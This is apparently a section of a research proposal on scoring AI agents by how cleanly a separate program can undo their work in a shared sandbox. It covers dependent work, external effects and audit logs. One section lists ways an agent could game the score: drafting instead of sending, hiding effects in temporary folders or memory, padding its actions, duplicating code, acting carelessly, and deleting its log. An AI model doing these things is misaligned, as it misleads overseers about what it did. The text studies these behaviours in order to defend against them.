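An agent completes several tasks in one sandbox, a closed copy of a working environment. The trainer then picks one task at random and has a separate program undo it, using only the files, Git commits and notes that the agent left and the log kept by the sandbox. The score is

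S = (changes reversed ÷ changes the task made) × (independent changes preserved ÷ all independent changes).

An independent change is one from another task that used nothing from the undone one. Suppose the first task adds a discount to a web shop and makes eight changes. Later tasks make 12 independent changes. The undo reverses seven of the eight but leaves behind a database column, because the agent added it by command and saved no way to remove it. It also loses one of the 12, a spelling correction that the agent had put in the same Git commit as the discount. The score is

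7/8 × 11/12 = 0.80.

The two shares are multiplied for the same reason as in Zhong and colleagues' reward. Erasing the whole sandbox would reverse everything and preserve nothing, and doing nothing would have the opposite result. Multiplying gives both a score of 0, whereas averaging would give each 0.5.

A separate program does the undoing because the score should measure the state the agent left its work in. If the agent did its own undoing, it could leave a mess and still score well by being good at repairs. The trainer should also vary the undo program, or the agent may learn habits that suit only one such program.

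To decide what the sandbox should look like after the undo, the trainer can replay the recorded actions of the independent tasks, leaving out those of the undone task. This follows Korth and colleagues' comparison with a history in which the faulty transaction never ran. If branching the sandbox takes as few resources as it does in Shepherd, the trainer could undo each task in its own copy and average the scores, which would give a less noisy training signal than undoing one task chosen at random.

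In most agent training, one task can't damage another. *HarnessX* (2026), for example, gives each attempt a fresh environment so that side effects can't carry over between tasks. The proposed score needs tasks that share an environment, because otherwise undoing one task could never damage another.

### Scoring dependent work and external effects

Suppose a further task used the discount to produce four price labels. Those labels should not survive unchanged, so they don't belong among the 12. They join the first share instead, and each counts as handled if the undo removes it, rebuilds it without the discount, or marks it for a person to check. If the undo handles three of the four, the score becomes

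(7 + 3)/(8 + 4) × 11/12 = 0.76.

Task designers should decide in advance which work is dependent. If the agent's notes decided it, an agent could improve its score by not recording its sources. Agents will also create links that the designers didn't plan, and these are harder to score because a log of what the agent read during each task doesn't show what it used. It is probably safest to leave doubtful items out of both shares.

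The sandbox also needs simulated mail, payment and booking services, so that the trainer can see external effects. The score could treat them like this:

| External effect | Credit when the undo program reverses the task |
|---|---|
| A booking that the program can cancel for a fee | Partial: cancelling a 300-euro flight for 40 euros earns 1 − 40/300, or 0.87 |
| An email that the task required | Full if the same people receive a suitable correction, otherwise none |
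| An email that the task did not require | None |

The partial credit resembles POLAR's lower score for actions that take effort to reverse. Giving credit for a correction rewards the agent for leaving a usable list of recipients.

Some tasks will allow less of the work to be undone than others. Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio that depends on a task's tools and is known before the work starts. A trainer could use such a figure to compare an agent's result with the best possible result for that task, so that the agent doesn't lose points for being given a job that involves sending mail.

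### How an agent could raise its score without doing better work

An agent trained to leave work that can be undone may avoid useful irreversible actions. If asked to send 20 invoices, it could write 20 drafts and stop, since drafts are easy to delete. POLAR's results in the shop show how much ordinary service can suffer when software refuses actions because they have a low chance of reversal. The trainer should therefore grade the tasks before the undo and multiply that grade by S, so that an agent that sends no invoices scores zero.

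This still may not teach an agent to ask the user when it is unsure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training on examples of bad behaviour. None of the trained versions learned to ask on new tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous. Training would probably need examples in which the agent asks, gets permission and then sends the message.

**Moving effects out of sight.** If the trainer compares only project files, the agent can score well by keeping data in a temporary folder, a background process or its own memory. It needn't intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Comparing the whole sandbox before and after each task would catch much of this, and any effect missing from the log could reduce S to 0. EvoUndo's perfect detection of missing effects is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately removed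 those effects from the lists. An agent in training would keep searching for places the check doesn't cover, so the trainer also needs checks that never affect the reward.

If each action counted as one change, an agent could make a failure count for less by splitting its work or adding trivial actions. If one change out of eight is left after an undo, the score is 7/8, but if one out of 40 is left, the score is 39/40. The trainer should count differences in the final state and group those that serve one purpose, however many edits or Git commits produced them.

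A subtler trick is to avoid sharing anything between pages, for example by giving every page of the web shop its own copy of the pricing code. Undoing one page would then never affect another, so S would be high, but anyone who later wanted to change the price rule would have to find every copy. Follow-up tasks that require such a change would expose the duplication, because the agent would have to work with the code it had left.

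An agent that expects an undo may check less before it acts. In the small games, the agents trained with automatic rollback attempted about as many bad moves as the others, since the environment cancelled the penalty. In the proposed scheme, the trainer should grade the tasks before the undo, and the undo should never improve the grade. A wrong date would then lower the agent's grade by the same amount whether or not the undo removed it cleanly. SRC's rule about needless changes would also help, by penalising an agent that breaks something and puts it back.

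Those rules apply only during training. Researchers could test whether the agent becomes careless in use by giving it the same tasks with and without a visible undo function and counting its errors before anyone undoes them.

### Keeping the record when the work is undone

An agent could also score well by deleting the evidence of what it did. The log therefore has to be outside the agent's control, and an undo must not roll it back. *L3M* (2026) describes a system with a log that programs can only add to. Rewinding an agent to an earlier turn restores the files its recorded actions changed and adds a marker to the log without removing any entries.

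The rewind can't undo external effects, so for those the log may be the only guide to what somebody still has to cancel or correct. People also need the log to trace dependent work, and to reverse the rewind if it turns out to be the mistake.

The agent can keep a record without continuing to treat everything in it as true. After the conference organiser corrects the date of the talk, the shared notes should list only 21 March. The log should still show that the notes previously listed 12 March, and which task read them then. The memory in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* similarly separates history from the current state.

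A complete log can also hold passwords, private messages and old customer data. Sah and colleagues recommend encrypting the saved values, restricting who can read them, removing sensitive details and deleting the values after a set period. An exact undo is impossible once the values are deleted, so that period should be longer than it usually takes to discover an error.
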